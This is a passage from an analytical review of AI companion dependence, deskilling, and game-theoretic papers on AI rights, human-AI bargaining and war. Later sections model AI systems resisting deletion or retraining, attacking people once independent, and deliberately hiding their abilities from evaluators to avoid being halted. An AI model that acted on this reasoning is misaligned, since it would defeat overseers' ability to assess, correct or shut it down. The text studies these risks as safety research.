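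Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether language models could find the behaviours. They gave three open models a message, with up to five messages on either side, and asked about one behaviour at a time. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up met their standard for accuracy. No set-up could find either of the two rarest, compulsive return and not needing other people, which are among the most worrying.

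The detectors would also perform worse in ordinary use, where the behaviour they look for is rarer. In the tests, one message in five showed it. If a detector caught 80% of such messages and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, 80% of its flags in the tests would be correct. But emotional dependence appeared in only about 1.4% of users' messages overall, and at that rate fewer than one flag in five would be correct. A flag from such a detector might justify asking the user a gentle question, but not cutting off their access.

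The company could use a detector's results to encourage a dependent user to call a friend, or to find the users who would put up with a higher price. Nguyen and colleagues warn that companies could use these signals to increase engagement.

### When dependence is benign

Many people with diabetes depend on insulin and are better off with it. The danger is that a supplier can exploit their need. Depending on a chatbot could likewise be good for someone, even though it gives the company that runs it power over them.

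The best evidence that AI companions benefit people concerns short-term loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief came largely from feeling heard. In a six-week study, college students given a wellness companion improved in emotional and general well-being relative to students who weren't. In one survey, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. This figure is self-reported and has no comparison group, but even a small true effect would matter a great deal.

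The benefit is less clear over longer periods. In another study in the same review, texting a randomly assigned student every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did, although the human pairs had briefly met in person first. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared relationship-seeking chatbots with relationship-avoiding ones. People's mood was about 2.5 percentage points better with the relationship-seeking chatbots, but this advantage faded over the sessions. After a month, these chatbots had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. People remained attached to the chatbots even as they found them less appealing.

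A month with a chatbot that encouraged attachment neither measurably helped nor measurably harmed people, which counts against strong claims of either benefit or harm. Everyone in the comparison used some kind of chatbot, so it cannot show whether they would have been better off with none. If attachment does outlast enjoyment, however, a company could keep its power over users after most of the benefit has gone.

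Time with a chatbot can also weaken a user's relationships with other people, which are often the best alternative to the chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use to less interaction with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. People whose friendships are failing may turn to chatbots, so this link alone doesn't show that chatbot use is the cause. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports the effect in its title, which suggests that some users' relationships recover when they stop using AI.

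### Losing the ability to work without AI

Skilled workers can come to depend on AI in a similar way to the firm that let its own staff go because it had an agent. Suppose a programmer produces 100 units of work a day alone and 130 with an AI assistant, so losing the assistant would reduce her output by 30. If she stops practising and her unaided output falls to 85, the reduction would be 45, even though the assistant is no better than before.

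The evidence is still limited, but it suggests that skills fade when people rely on AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In procedures without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The drop is more worrying because the doctors were experienced. But the study was observational, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain some of the drop.

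Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they later averaged 50% on a quiz taken without it, compared with 67% for the others. This shows that people may fail to gain a skill, rather than lose one they already have, but it leaves a new employee in much the same position as someone who has lost the skill.

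People who use AI for work they can't do themselves may also be unable to check it. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on AI more when checking its output took more effort. If customers can't check the work, a provider could lower its quality to save computing power, or favour a partner's products, with less risk of being noticed.

Skill loss makes people dependent on AI in general, but not necessarily on one company. If three companies sell equally good assistants, a programmer who can't work without one can still switch between them, so none can charge her much more than the others. But if the companies raise prices together, or only one assistant is good enough, she has to pay or accept a large fall in output.

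### What reduces the power

Good alternatives limit what a provider can demand, but a rival companion app is a poor alternative if it has no data about the user. Data portability, the ability to take one's data to another provider, addresses this. In the earlier example, if the user could take her history with her and this raised the rival app's value to her from 30 to 42, she would lose only 3 by switching, and her current app could charge at most 13 instead of 25.

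Knox and colleagues recommend portability and a published plan for what happens if a product closes, but nobody has yet shown that either works for AI companions. There is some evidence for portability from telephones, where Viard (2007), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?*, found that AT&T reduced its margins on business contracts after American firms gained the right to keep their toll-free numbers when changing provider. A companion is harder to move than a phone number because the same memories may produce a different personality when another model uses them.

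There is better evidence on retaining skills. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave Turkish high-school students one of two chatbots for maths practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice results even more and largely removed the harm in the exam. Nguyen and colleagues similarly propose that AI companions could ask users what they think before offering a judgment. A company paid for engagement may have little reason to build such features, since users who learn to manage alone may leave.

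A duty of care would give the company a reason to protect its users, by making it liable if it failed to take reasonable steps to do so. American courts have mostly rejected comparable claims against makers of video games and fast food, and gamblers rarely win when they sue casinos over addiction. Knox and colleagues expect lawsuits over AI companions to face similar difficulties, especially where the harm is purely emotional. But the lawsuits have already had some effect. After families sued over teenagers' suicides, Character.AI announced that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended chats. It is not known whether this has reduced harm.

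Many legislators have chosen disclosure instead. A California law requires companion chatbots to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, doubts this will help much. In an interview for Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, she said that almost all users already know they are talking to an AI, and that knowing it doesn't stop them from responding socially.

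A rule against manipulating users who are trying to end a conversation would be fairly easy to enforce. A regulator could repeat De Freitas and colleagues' test by sending each app a few hundred scripted goodbyes and reading the replies. Unlike monitoring users for signs of overreliance, this wouldn't require reading private conversations.

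## Can the gains from working together outweigh the gains from attack?

A company that profits from its users may overcharge them or make it hard for them to leave, but it has no reason to destroy them, because it would lose their money. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving advanced AI systems a similar reason not to attack people by granting them rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue. A system that gains more by trading with people than by attacking them would then have reason to trade, even if its goals had little to do with human welfare.

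The argument concerns AI systems that are about as capable as people and have goals that partly conflict with human goals. People can switch off a much weaker system, and a much stronger one might defeat them at no risk to itself.

### Why both sides attack

Under current law, the company that owns an AI system may delete or retrain it at any time. Salib and Goldstein argue that it often will, because a system whose goals overlap with the company's by 40% is worth much less to the company than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. The company also gets the whole benefit of shutting the system down, while the system might retaliate against anyone who could help the company. The system has reason to resist, like Omohundro's chess robot.

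In this model, people attack by switching the AI system off, retraining it or taking total control of it. The system attacks by stopping people from pursuing their own goals. Both sides have reason to make their attacks permanent, because a partly defeated opponent can strike back. The table shows the payoffs that Salib and Goldstein chose, with the AI system's first.

| | Humans attack | Humans keep the peace |
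|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI keeps the peace | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would give them 3,000 each.

This result depends only on the order of the payoffs. That order assumes that the winner of a one-sided attack gets to use what the loser would have used, that fighting destroys some of what both sides want, that mutual attack destroys the most, and that striking first is better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein accept that a stag hunt or a game of Chicken could also describe the situation. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. They also treat all people as one player and all AI systems as another.

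Threatening to punish the system wouldn't help here, because a system that already expects people to destroy it has nothing more to lose. Threats could deter it only if it first had something it wanted to keep.

### Protection without pay

Suppose a law forbids people from deleting an AI system or changing its goals without good reason, but lets the owner make it work full time. People can then exploit the system or leave it alone, and the system can attack or obey.

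| | Humans exploit | Humans leave it in peace |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI obeys | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

A system that people exploit gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. People get 3,500 by exploiting an obedient system and 3,000 by leaving it alone, so they exploit it. Both sides do better than they would in a war. But if people stopped exploiting the system out of kindness, they would put themselves in danger, because it could then get 5,000 by attacking them.

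This peace is also fragile. In the original game, when only people attack, they get 5,000 and the system gets nothing. The law in effect moves 1,500 of that to the system. It has to move more than 1,000, or the system will do better by fighting. It also has to leave people with more than 3,000, or they will do better by leaving the system in peace, which would give it an incentive to attack. Both conditions can hold only if there is more than 4,000 to divide.

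Salib and Goldstein show that if a one-sided attack pays 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no transfer can satisfy both sides. If the system gets a little over 1,000, people are left with less than 2,999, so the exploit-and-obey outcome disappears.

The system also has reason to doubt that the law will last. Everything the law gives the system is something people could otherwise have taken, so people always have a reason to weaken the law. If AI systems are growing stronger, people also have a reason to attack while they still can, and a system that foresees this has reason to attack first.

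### Many small trades

A contract can leave both sides better off. In the article's example, a buyer and a seller each have 1 without a sale and 3 after an honest one. But if nothing stops cheating, a buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and leaves the seller with 0, and a seller who takes the money without delivering also gets 5. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so no sale takes place. If a court makes the cheater pay compensation, cheating yields only 2, so honest trade is the best choice for both.

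People and AI systems couldn't rule out war by contract, because if one side broke the contract and won, nobody would be left to sue it, and perhaps no court to hear the case. But a court can enforce a smaller agreement, such as one in which an AI system designs a vaccine in return for an hour of computing time.

The right to make contracts would be worth little without the other two rights. If the system couldn't own property, its owner could confiscate whatever it earned. If it couldn't sue over damage, people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms.

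A single trade gives each side 3, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. But trade can continue, while a decisive attack happens only once. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001. Salib and Goldstein conclude that long-run trade yields more than attack, so each side does best by staying peaceful if the other does.

Salib and Goldstein's model counts gains in a way that favours trade, however. A side that attacks gets a total of 5,000 whenever the attack comes, so the total leaves out the 3,000 that a side would already have earned by trading 1,000 times first. If it kept those earnings, it would have 8,000. The choice at any moment would then depend on how much trade is still to come, as it does for a state that expects an embargo. Salib and Goldstein note that peace requires trade to have no known end. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, attacking would gain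 a side more than trading once too few trades remained.

They also ignore discounting, which means counting later gains for less than earlier ones. They write that it would generally just mean more trades were necessary, but that is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000. The series is worth more than 5,000 only if the drop is smaller than 0.06% per trade.

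The same limit applies to the chance, after each round, that trade stops, perhaps because the system no longer needs people. That chance would have to stay below about 20% a year with one trade a day, or about 3% a year with one trade a week. These percentages depend on the invented payoffs of 3 and 5,000, but they show that trade must be large or frequent as well as potentially endless.

### How much trade is enough?

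A simpler calculation adds the gains from trade to the original peace payoff of 3,000. Attacking a peaceful partner yields 5,000, so trade must add more than 2,000 to each side's payoff before peace is the best reply to peace. Gains of 1,500 would raise the peace payoff to only 4,500, so attack would still be better, but gains of 2,500 would raise it to 5,500, which is enough.

Trade can keep the peace only if both sides gain enough from it. If trade added 4,000 to the AI system's payoff but only 1,000 to people's, people could get 5,000 by attacking but only 4,000 by keeping the peace. They would attack, and the system would do better to fight back than to keep trading.

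When attack yields less, trade doesn't have to add as much. If a one-sided attack yields 3,999, any gain from trade above 999 is enough, so trade can more easily outweigh attack in the case where basic protection fails. Dependence can also reduce the gains from attack, as when a system needs people to run the power stations that supply its computers.

But however large the gains from trade, a side that is attacked still gets 0 if it stays peaceful and 1,000 if it attacks too. Mutual attack therefore remains an equilibrium, and the game has become a stag hunt. Whether peace is the better choice depends on how likely the other side is to stay peaceful.

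| Trade adds | Peace pays | Chance of a peaceful partner must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2,001 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 8,000 | 25% |
| 11,000 | 14,000 | 10% |

In the second row, for example, a side that thinks the other is equally likely to keep the peace or attack expects 3,000 from keeping the peace (half of 6,000) and 3,000 from attacking (half of 5,000 plus half of 1,000). If trade only just made peace worthwhile, both sides would need almost complete trust to keep it, while very profitable trade would let them keep the peace despite serious doubts.

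Salib and Goldstein recognise that the new game is a stag hunt, but argue that cooperation is still the rational choice, partly because it is risk-dominant, meaning that it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other side is equally likely to cooperate or attack. With their main payoffs, cooperation is risk-dominant only once peace yields more than 6,000, which requires more than 2,000 trades. In the smaller example in their appendix, a one-sided attack yields 10, mutual attack yields 2 and three rounds of trade yield 12. The expected payoff at even odds is then 6 for either choice, so cooperation becomes risk-dominant only with a fourth round.

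People could also build trust by granting the rights early, while they can still control AI systems. By doing so, they would give up some of what they could otherwise take from those systems, so an insincere government would have less reason to grant the rights than to make a promise that required no sacrifice.

Some evidence suggests that trade can build peace among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But both studies concern humans, and in neither study could one group expect to become far more capable than the other within a few years.

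### Comparative advantage

Trade lasts only while people have something to sell. At first they could sell land or computers, but once they had sold those, they would have only their labour. The principle of comparative advantage explains why an AI system might buy that labour even if it were better than people at everything.

Suppose an AI system can make 100 units of A or 50 units of B in an hour, while a human can make 1 unit of A or 2 units of B. The system makes A 100 times as fast as the human and B 25 times as fast. But to make one unit of B, the system has to give up 2 units of A, while the human gives up only half a unit.

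If they trade at one A per B, a human can spend an hour making 2 B and exchange them for 2 A, twice as much A as the human could have made in that time. The system would have needed 2.4 minutes to make 2 B, and it can use that time to make 4 A instead. It gives the human 2 A, so it gains 2 A from each hour of human work.

This shows that trading with the human is better for the system than leaving the human alone, but not that it is better than taking the human's resources. Suppose the land and energy that a human uses in an hour would let the system make 1% more, which is 1 A. The system then gains more from trading, which yields 2 A, than from displacing the human, even if displacement took no effort. If those resources would let it make 3% more, it would gain 3 A by taking them, which is more than it gains by trading. Trade would then no longer protect the human, although the risk of losing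 a fight might still deter the system.

The human could offer the system a lower price for B. A human who can make 1 A an hour alone gains from trade at any price above half an A per B, and near that price the system gains almost 3 A from each hour the human works. People might therefore have to give up nearly all the gains from trade to remain worth more to the system than the resources they use.

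Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI system generally gains more from trade with people as it becomes more powerful, because its own time and computers become more valuable. In this example, whether it gains more depends on what it gets better at making. If its output of A doubles and its output of B stays the same, making one B itself takes time in which it could have made 4 A, and its gain from an hour of human work rises from 2 A to 6 A. If its output of both doubles, it still gains only 2 A from that hour, but the resources the human uses become twice as valuable to it. General progress can therefore make attack more attractive without making trade more attractive.

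An AI system can copy itself, so it is more likely to run short of chips or energy than of time. Salib and Goldstein describe a system that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. People don't need advanced chips to live, so if the system is short of those, it may hire people to maintain its servers and pay them with energy or vaccine formulas. If it is short of energy, it has reason to take power stations instead.

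They suggest that a very capable system might solve an energy shortage by developing fusion power, and that chips would then be the limiting factor. That is possible, but every additional chip also needs energy, so a system that kept building chips could run short of energy again.

### How well do people and AI systems work together now?

Researchers have measured a related kind of complementarity in hundreds of experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes augmentation, in which a person does better with AI than alone, from synergy, in which the pair does better than either alone. Synergy is closer to what economists mean by complementarity, although many of the scores can't be added together. For example, if a doctor is right in 70% of cases and an AI system in 80%, their combined accuracy can't be 150%.

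In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Much depended on which one that was. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), pairs outperformed the person by 0.46 when the person was better alone, and did 0.54 worse than the AI when the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses came mainly in making decisions, while pairs gained when creating content. It also notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no overall effect in either direction.

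*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated successor to that review, found much the same with newer studies that include generative AI. Across 1,955 results, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the only 171 results that also measured the AI working alone, the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The margin of error for that shortfall runs from 0.18 to 0.52, so it is unclear whether it has grown since 2024. The results also vary widely between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

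A human partner can make an AI system's results worse. Suppose an AI system is right in 80 cases out of 100 and a person in 70. Both are right in 58 cases, both are wrong in 8, and only one is right in the other 34 (the AI in 22 and the person in 12). Somebody who always knew which one to believe would get 92 right. A person who tossed a coin whenever the two disagreed would get about 75 right, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone.

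In *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario (2026) proves that a team that always adopts one partner's answer can never beat the perfect chooser, who gets 92 here. To beat the perfect chooser, the team would need an answer that neither partner gave. For instance, if the true value is 100 and the partners estimate 90 and 120, their average of 105 is closer than either estimate.

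These findings don't refute the argument from comparative advantage. In many of the experiments the person and the AI work on the same decision, whereas in the trading example each makes something different and nobody has to decide whom to believe. But the findings suggest that when an AI system is better at a decision, its owner may gain by removing people from that decision. Companies that want people to remain useful would do better to give them separate work than to have them approve the system's answers.

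### Do people keep faith with machines?

An AI system deciding whether to trade with people would also have to consider whether they would keep their promises to it. Experiments suggest that people cooperate significantly less with an AI agent than with another person when they know which they are dealing with. Researchers call the tendency to take advantage of a cooperative machine "algorithm exploitation".

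Karpus and colleagues report in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* that the tendency doesn't appear in every culture, which suggests that it depends partly on what people have learned to consider acceptable. The paper also cites earlier studies in which adding a bot to a group of people improved cooperation. In other studies it cites, an AI agent led people to cooperate over repeated rounds when they were unsure whether their partner was human. An agent might therefore gain cooperation by hiding what it is, but people who discovered the deception would have reason to trust the next agent less.

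The experiments are weak evidence of how people would treat an AI system that owned property, because a program in a laboratory game has no use for the points it loses, so a player may see no harm in taking them. The results suggest that AI systems shouldn't rely on goodwill alone. A court that makes cheats pay compensation removes the gain from cheating a machine, whatever the cheats feel about machines. But judges and legislators would have to uphold such contracts, and some of them may share the players' attitude.

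### Objections to AI rights

An AI system with property could save its earnings, buy more computers or weapons, and attack once it was strong enough. Salib and Goldstein reply that if AI systems had no rights, both sides would attack anyway, so at worst trade delays the war. They admit that the delay could make the war more destructive for people. But this would happen only if a system of roughly human ability used its rights to become so powerful that it had nothing to fear from people or to gain from trading with them.

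To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems from improving their own abilities without human oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence. It could also require them to keep records of how they use computing power. Because a violation might do no immediate damage, the penalty would depend on how much it helped the system escape control. Salib and Goldstein would also withhold any right to privacy or to make copies.

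Salib and Goldstein's reply depends on the claim that war is almost certain without rights. If people can keep an AI system under control, or if the game without rights is already a stag hunt, then giving the system money could create a new danger. They answer that a controllable system would remain controllable with rights, and that one that needed only some extra money to become dangerous was probably never controllable. This settles part of the disagreement by definition, but a government would still have to decide which kind of system it faced before seeing what the system did with the money.

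An AI system's growing power can also hurt people without a war. In another of the article's examples, a war would destroy a fifth of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side expects 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than that. If the AI system became strong enough to win nine times out of ten, it would expect 72% from fighting and people would expect 8%. The peace would hold, but it could leave people with little more than 8%, because the system's greater leverage would have lowered their disagreement point.

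Some political scientists think that law has little effect when the stakes are this high, because no court can restrain a party strong enough to ignore it. Salib and Goldstein answer that an AI company and the police who protect its property follow the law in ordinary times, and that a judge is unlikely to enforce an AI system's contract unless the law provides for it. Even if law couldn't change the payoffs, it could show each side what the other intended to do, which players in a stag hunt need to know.

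AI companies might also object that they would earn less from a system that kept part of its income. *AI Rights for Human Safety* concedes that people could extract more from a weak system by controlling it completely, and treats giving up that extra gain as part of what makes an early grant of rights convincing. But the company would give up the income while everyone would share the benefit of peace, so it has little reason to do so voluntarily.

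Voters may not be keen on AI rights either. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a forum post that explores the idea, admits that granting rights to AI systems because they show signs of misalignment appears risky and would probably be very unpopular. But Salib and Goldstein think their case for AI rights is easier to make than one based on AI suffering, because it offers people safety in return. They note that people have done little to stop the mistreatment of farm animals, even though animals can suffer.

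People might also find it hard to take the rights back after granting them too early, though Salib and Goldstein expect that people would quickly unite to revoke them after a frightening attack by an AI system. The prospect of revocation makes an early grant less risky for people, but it also gives AI systems less reason to rely on the rights. A peaceful system could lose everything it owned because a different system had attacked somebody. The model leaves this problem out because it treats all AI systems as one player. A law that took property only from the systems responsible for an attack would leave the others a reason to keep the peace, provided investigators could identify the responsible systems.

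## What happens when AI no longer needs people?

Trade gives an AI system a reason to stay at peace with people only while they supply something it wants. A system much more capable than the ones Salib and Goldstein consider might need nothing from people and have little to fear from them.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a bargaining model to examine what happens as AI approaches the point of no longer needing people. It concludes that mutual benefit can't replace alignment, because once AI neither needs nor fears people, they stay as well off as they were before AI only if it cares about them. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Mohseni used Anthropic's Claude to help with the mathematics, but readers can check the main results, which take only a few lines of algebra. It is harder to judge whether the model's assumptions are realistic.

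### Dividing the world's resources

In the model, all people form one party and all AI systems form the other. They divide one unit of resources, which stands for all the land, energy and materials that people value.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| κ (capability) | How much of its goal the AI achieves per unit of resources |
| θ (independence) | The fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps without people's help |
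| α (alignment) | The weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI gives to people's payoff rather than its own goal |
| γ | What the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce |
| δ | The fraction of their pre-AI payoff that people lose if bargaining fails |
| x_h | The share of resources that leaves people as well off as before AI |
| x̄ | The share that people need to keep working and to maintain their institutions and infrastructure |

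Before AI, people had the whole unit of resources, which gave them a payoff of about 0.632 out of a maximum of 1. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive when people use them. People's payoff from a share *x* is then 1 − e^(−4*x*), so a quarter of the resources gives them the same 0.632, and x_h is 0.25.

Now suppose the AI gives no weight to people (α = 0) and has an independence of 0.6. If it takes all the resources and works alone, it produces 60% of its maximum. If it leaves people a quarter and they help it, it produces 75%, so both sides gain. It would give up as much as 40% of the resources for their help. If its independence rises to 0.8, it will give up at most 20%, which is less than people need to be as well off as before. In general, an exchange can leave both sides above their no-interaction baselines only when

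θ < 1 − max(x_h, x̄)

If people need a share of 0.05 to keep working, x_h is the larger of the two and the limit is 0.75. Comparative advantage can keep θ below 1, but people's help must also be worth more to the AI than the resources they need.

The condition doesn't depend on the AI's capability. With an independence of 0.6, an AI with capability κ = 10 produces 6 alone and 7.5 with people's help, while an AI with κ = 100 produces 60 alone and 75 with help. People's help raises output by 25% in both cases, so a more capable AI threatens exchange only if it also needs people less.

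Even when a good bargain is possible, people may not get it. Suppose people would lose half their pre-AI payoff if bargaining failed (δ = 0.5), perhaps because the AI would outbid them for energy. An AI with an independence of 0.6 and all the bargaining power would then leave them with just under 10% of the resources, although it would be willing to give up 40%. With equal bargaining power, people would get about 23%, still slightly less than they need. Mohseni also gives an example in which AI gradually becomes more capable, more independent and better at bargaining. Exchange stops keeping people above their baseline when θ is only about 0.34, although the limit there is 0.67.

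People also have leverage if they can impose costs on the AI. The AI will accept an agreement that keeps people above their baseline only if x_h is less than 1 − θ + γ. At full independence, γ must therefore exceed x_h. Suppose people could destroy 3 units of the AI's output. If κ = 10, γ is 0.3, which is enough to protect a share of 0.25, but if κ = 100, γ is only 0.03. This leverage also gives the AI a reason to disarm people, since it would do better if they didn't exist.

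### How aligned would an independent AI have to be?

Suppose the AI is fully independent and people can't impose any costs on it. If it has κ = 10, leaving people a quarter of the resources reduces its output by 2.5 and gives them a payoff of 0.632. It prefers to do this only if it values a unit of people's payoff about four times as much as a unit of its own output, which means that α must be at least 0.80. The general condition is

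α ≥ κx_h / (κx_h + 0.632)

For κ = 100, alignment must be at least 0.98 no matter how the two sides bargain. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the requirements rise to 0.87 and 0.99.

The numbers depend on the units, and there is no natural exchange rate between human welfare and, say, the number of primes an AI system has found. The table shows how the minimum changes if people's payoff is counted in units a tenth as large, so that 0.632 becomes 6.32. It also shows how the minimum changes if the resources people hold become more productive as fast as the AI becomes more capable.

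| Capability κ | Minimum alignment | With smaller units for people's payoff | If human productivity rises as fast as κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

A developer therefore could not look for an alignment score of 0.80 in a test. But whatever the units, the minimum alignment in the first two columns of results approaches 1 as capability grows.

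That result depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. As the AI becomes more capable, the value of an extra unit of resources to the AI must grow without limit relative to its value to people. An AI whose goal is to find as many primes as possible might fit this description, while one whose goal is to prove a single theorem probably wouldn't.

The premise also fails in the last column, where x_h falls from 0.25 to 0.025 and then 0.0025. The resources needed to satisfy people shrink as fast as the AI finds better uses for people's resources. Mohseni doubts that this could continue indefinitely, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only so far.

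He also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. About 42% of them required an alignment of at least 0.9 when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and none did when the value didn't grow with capability. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and aren't probabilities, but they show how much of the need for near-perfect alignment comes from assuming this growth.

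The AI must also care about people's actual welfare. It might instead learn to care about something easier to measure, such as how satisfied people say they are. If only half of its apparent concern for welfare is concern for actual welfare, an apparent alignment of 0.9 is equivalent to an actual alignment of 0.82. If only a quarter is, the equivalent is 0.69.

### Which assumptions matter most?

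Mohseni assumes that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable, but the model can't test this assumption. Full independence would require AI that can do all human work and robots that can build and maintain the whole supply chain for computing. AI might never become fully independent if new tasks for people keep appearing. Mohseni recommends tracking both what AI can do and how much of the labour, chips and power it uses still depends on people.

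The assumption that γ is zero also matters, because it means that if bargaining fails, the AI gets as much as if it held every resource. But people hold those resources today. If a breakdown left them holding 30% of the land and power stations, a fully independent AI would produce 30% less than its maximum, so γ would be 0.3. That is enough to protect a share of 0.25. Holding resources therefore gives people leverage, as long as the AI can't seize them too easily. Mohseni's model allows for this, but he leaves it out of his figures for the required alignment.

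The pre-AI baseline is also only one possible standard. People could be better off than before AI and still receive a tiny share of what AI produces, which many would consider unfair. The model treats people as a single party, so they could be better off on average even if most of them became poorer.

### Promises from a growing power

People have most of their leverage while AI still needs them. They might use it to make the AI promise to treat them well later, but the AI would have little reason to keep the promise once it became much stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon and Robert Powell used it to explain why states fight wars even though both sides would prefer a peaceful settlement.

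Suppose people and an AI system divide 100 units of resources now and another 100 later. A war now would destroy a fifth of the total, and the winner would take the remaining 160. People have a 90% chance of winning, so they would get 144 units on average by fighting now. If they wait, their chance of winning falls to 10%.

The AI could give people all 100 units now. But later it could expect 72 from a war over the second 100, even allowing for what the war would destroy, so it would leave people with no more than 28. People would then get at most 128 from peace, so they do better to attack. If the AI could bind itself to giving them 75 in each period, they would get 150 and it would get 50, instead of the 16 it can expect from war. Both would prefer this deal to war, but people have no reason to believe that the AI will keep it.

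A smaller change in power makes peace easier. If people's chance of winning fell only to 70%, the AI would expect 24 from a later war and could leave them as much as 76. Peace would then be worth up to 176 to people, more than the 144 they expect from fighting now.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that large, sudden shifts in power between people and AI are especially likely. Developers keep training more capable systems, some abilities may appear abruptly, and AI may speed up its own development. He therefore proposes capping increases in AI capabilities.

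Some compromises would change the balance of power. An AI system that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later dispute, while people become weaker if they allow the system to improve itself. Israel faced a similar problem over the Golan Heights in 1967, because whoever held the high ground would gain a military advantage.

Goldstein's argument applies to AI systems roughly as powerful as humans, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power widens. The danger of war is therefore greatest during the transition, when each side can still hurt the other. The same reasoning can apply to governments competing to build AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that a state may have reason to attack a rival before the rival develops a superintelligent system.

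People might stop AI development instead of starting a war. In Mohseni's two-period version of the model, they can halt the transition and keep their current agreement with the AI. They do so when they expect a worse deal later, even if both sides would gain from continuing on better terms.

A moderately aligned AI can make this problem worse. In one example, people halted development unnecessarily in 65% of the possible later situations with an unaligned AI, and in 86% with an AI whose alignment was 0.8. The more aligned AI had given them a better deal in the first period, so they had more to lose by continuing. Once alignment reached 0.998, they never halted unnecessarily.

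An enforceable commitment would also solve the problem, but it would have to bind a system that might later outwit the people enforcing it. Mohseni therefore recommends building such commitments while people can still halt the transition. The legal rights and duties that Salib and Goldstein propose would also have to remain enforceable against such a system.

### Why a capable AI might hide its abilities

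If people plan to halt any AI system that becomes too capable, a capable system has a reason to appear weaker. Suppose it would gain 10 from continuing to run, and evaluators would catch it hiding its abilities 40% of the time. Hiding gives it a 60% chance of continuing, for an expected gain of 6, so it benefits overall if hiding loses it less than 6 in other ways.

An aligned system can also have reason to hide its abilities. People can't tell it apart from a misaligned one, so they would halt both, and it may expect to do more good if it continues. In Mohseni's model, both types hide when they benefit from hiding and highly capable systems are rare enough. Discovering that a system hid its abilities is then no evidence of whether it is aligned.

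The result depends on what aligned and misaligned systems each lose by hiding their abilities. If a developer succeeded in training aligned systems to value honesty, those systems might lose more by hiding than they could gain by continuing to operate, in which case only the misaligned systems would hide. An incentive to hide doesn't show that a system will do it. Mohseni cites research in which language models could be made to underperform deliberately on tests of their abilities. This shows that current models are capable of hiding, but not that they would choose to do it to avoid a shutdown.

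Hidden abilities also make war more likely, because the two sides may disagree about who would win. If a war would destroy a fifth of the resources and each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56% of the original total from fighting. No peaceful division can give both that much. Goldstein expects such disagreements because nobody has seen a war between people and AI, and scores on tests of AI capabilities are weak evidence of who would win one.

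Mohseni recommends that decisions to halt AI not depend on capability alone. If people halted only the systems they couldn't verify as safe, a capable and aligned system would have a reason to cooperate with verification. This would help only if verification were reliable, since otherwise a misaligned system could pass too.

### Would an independent AI leave people alone?

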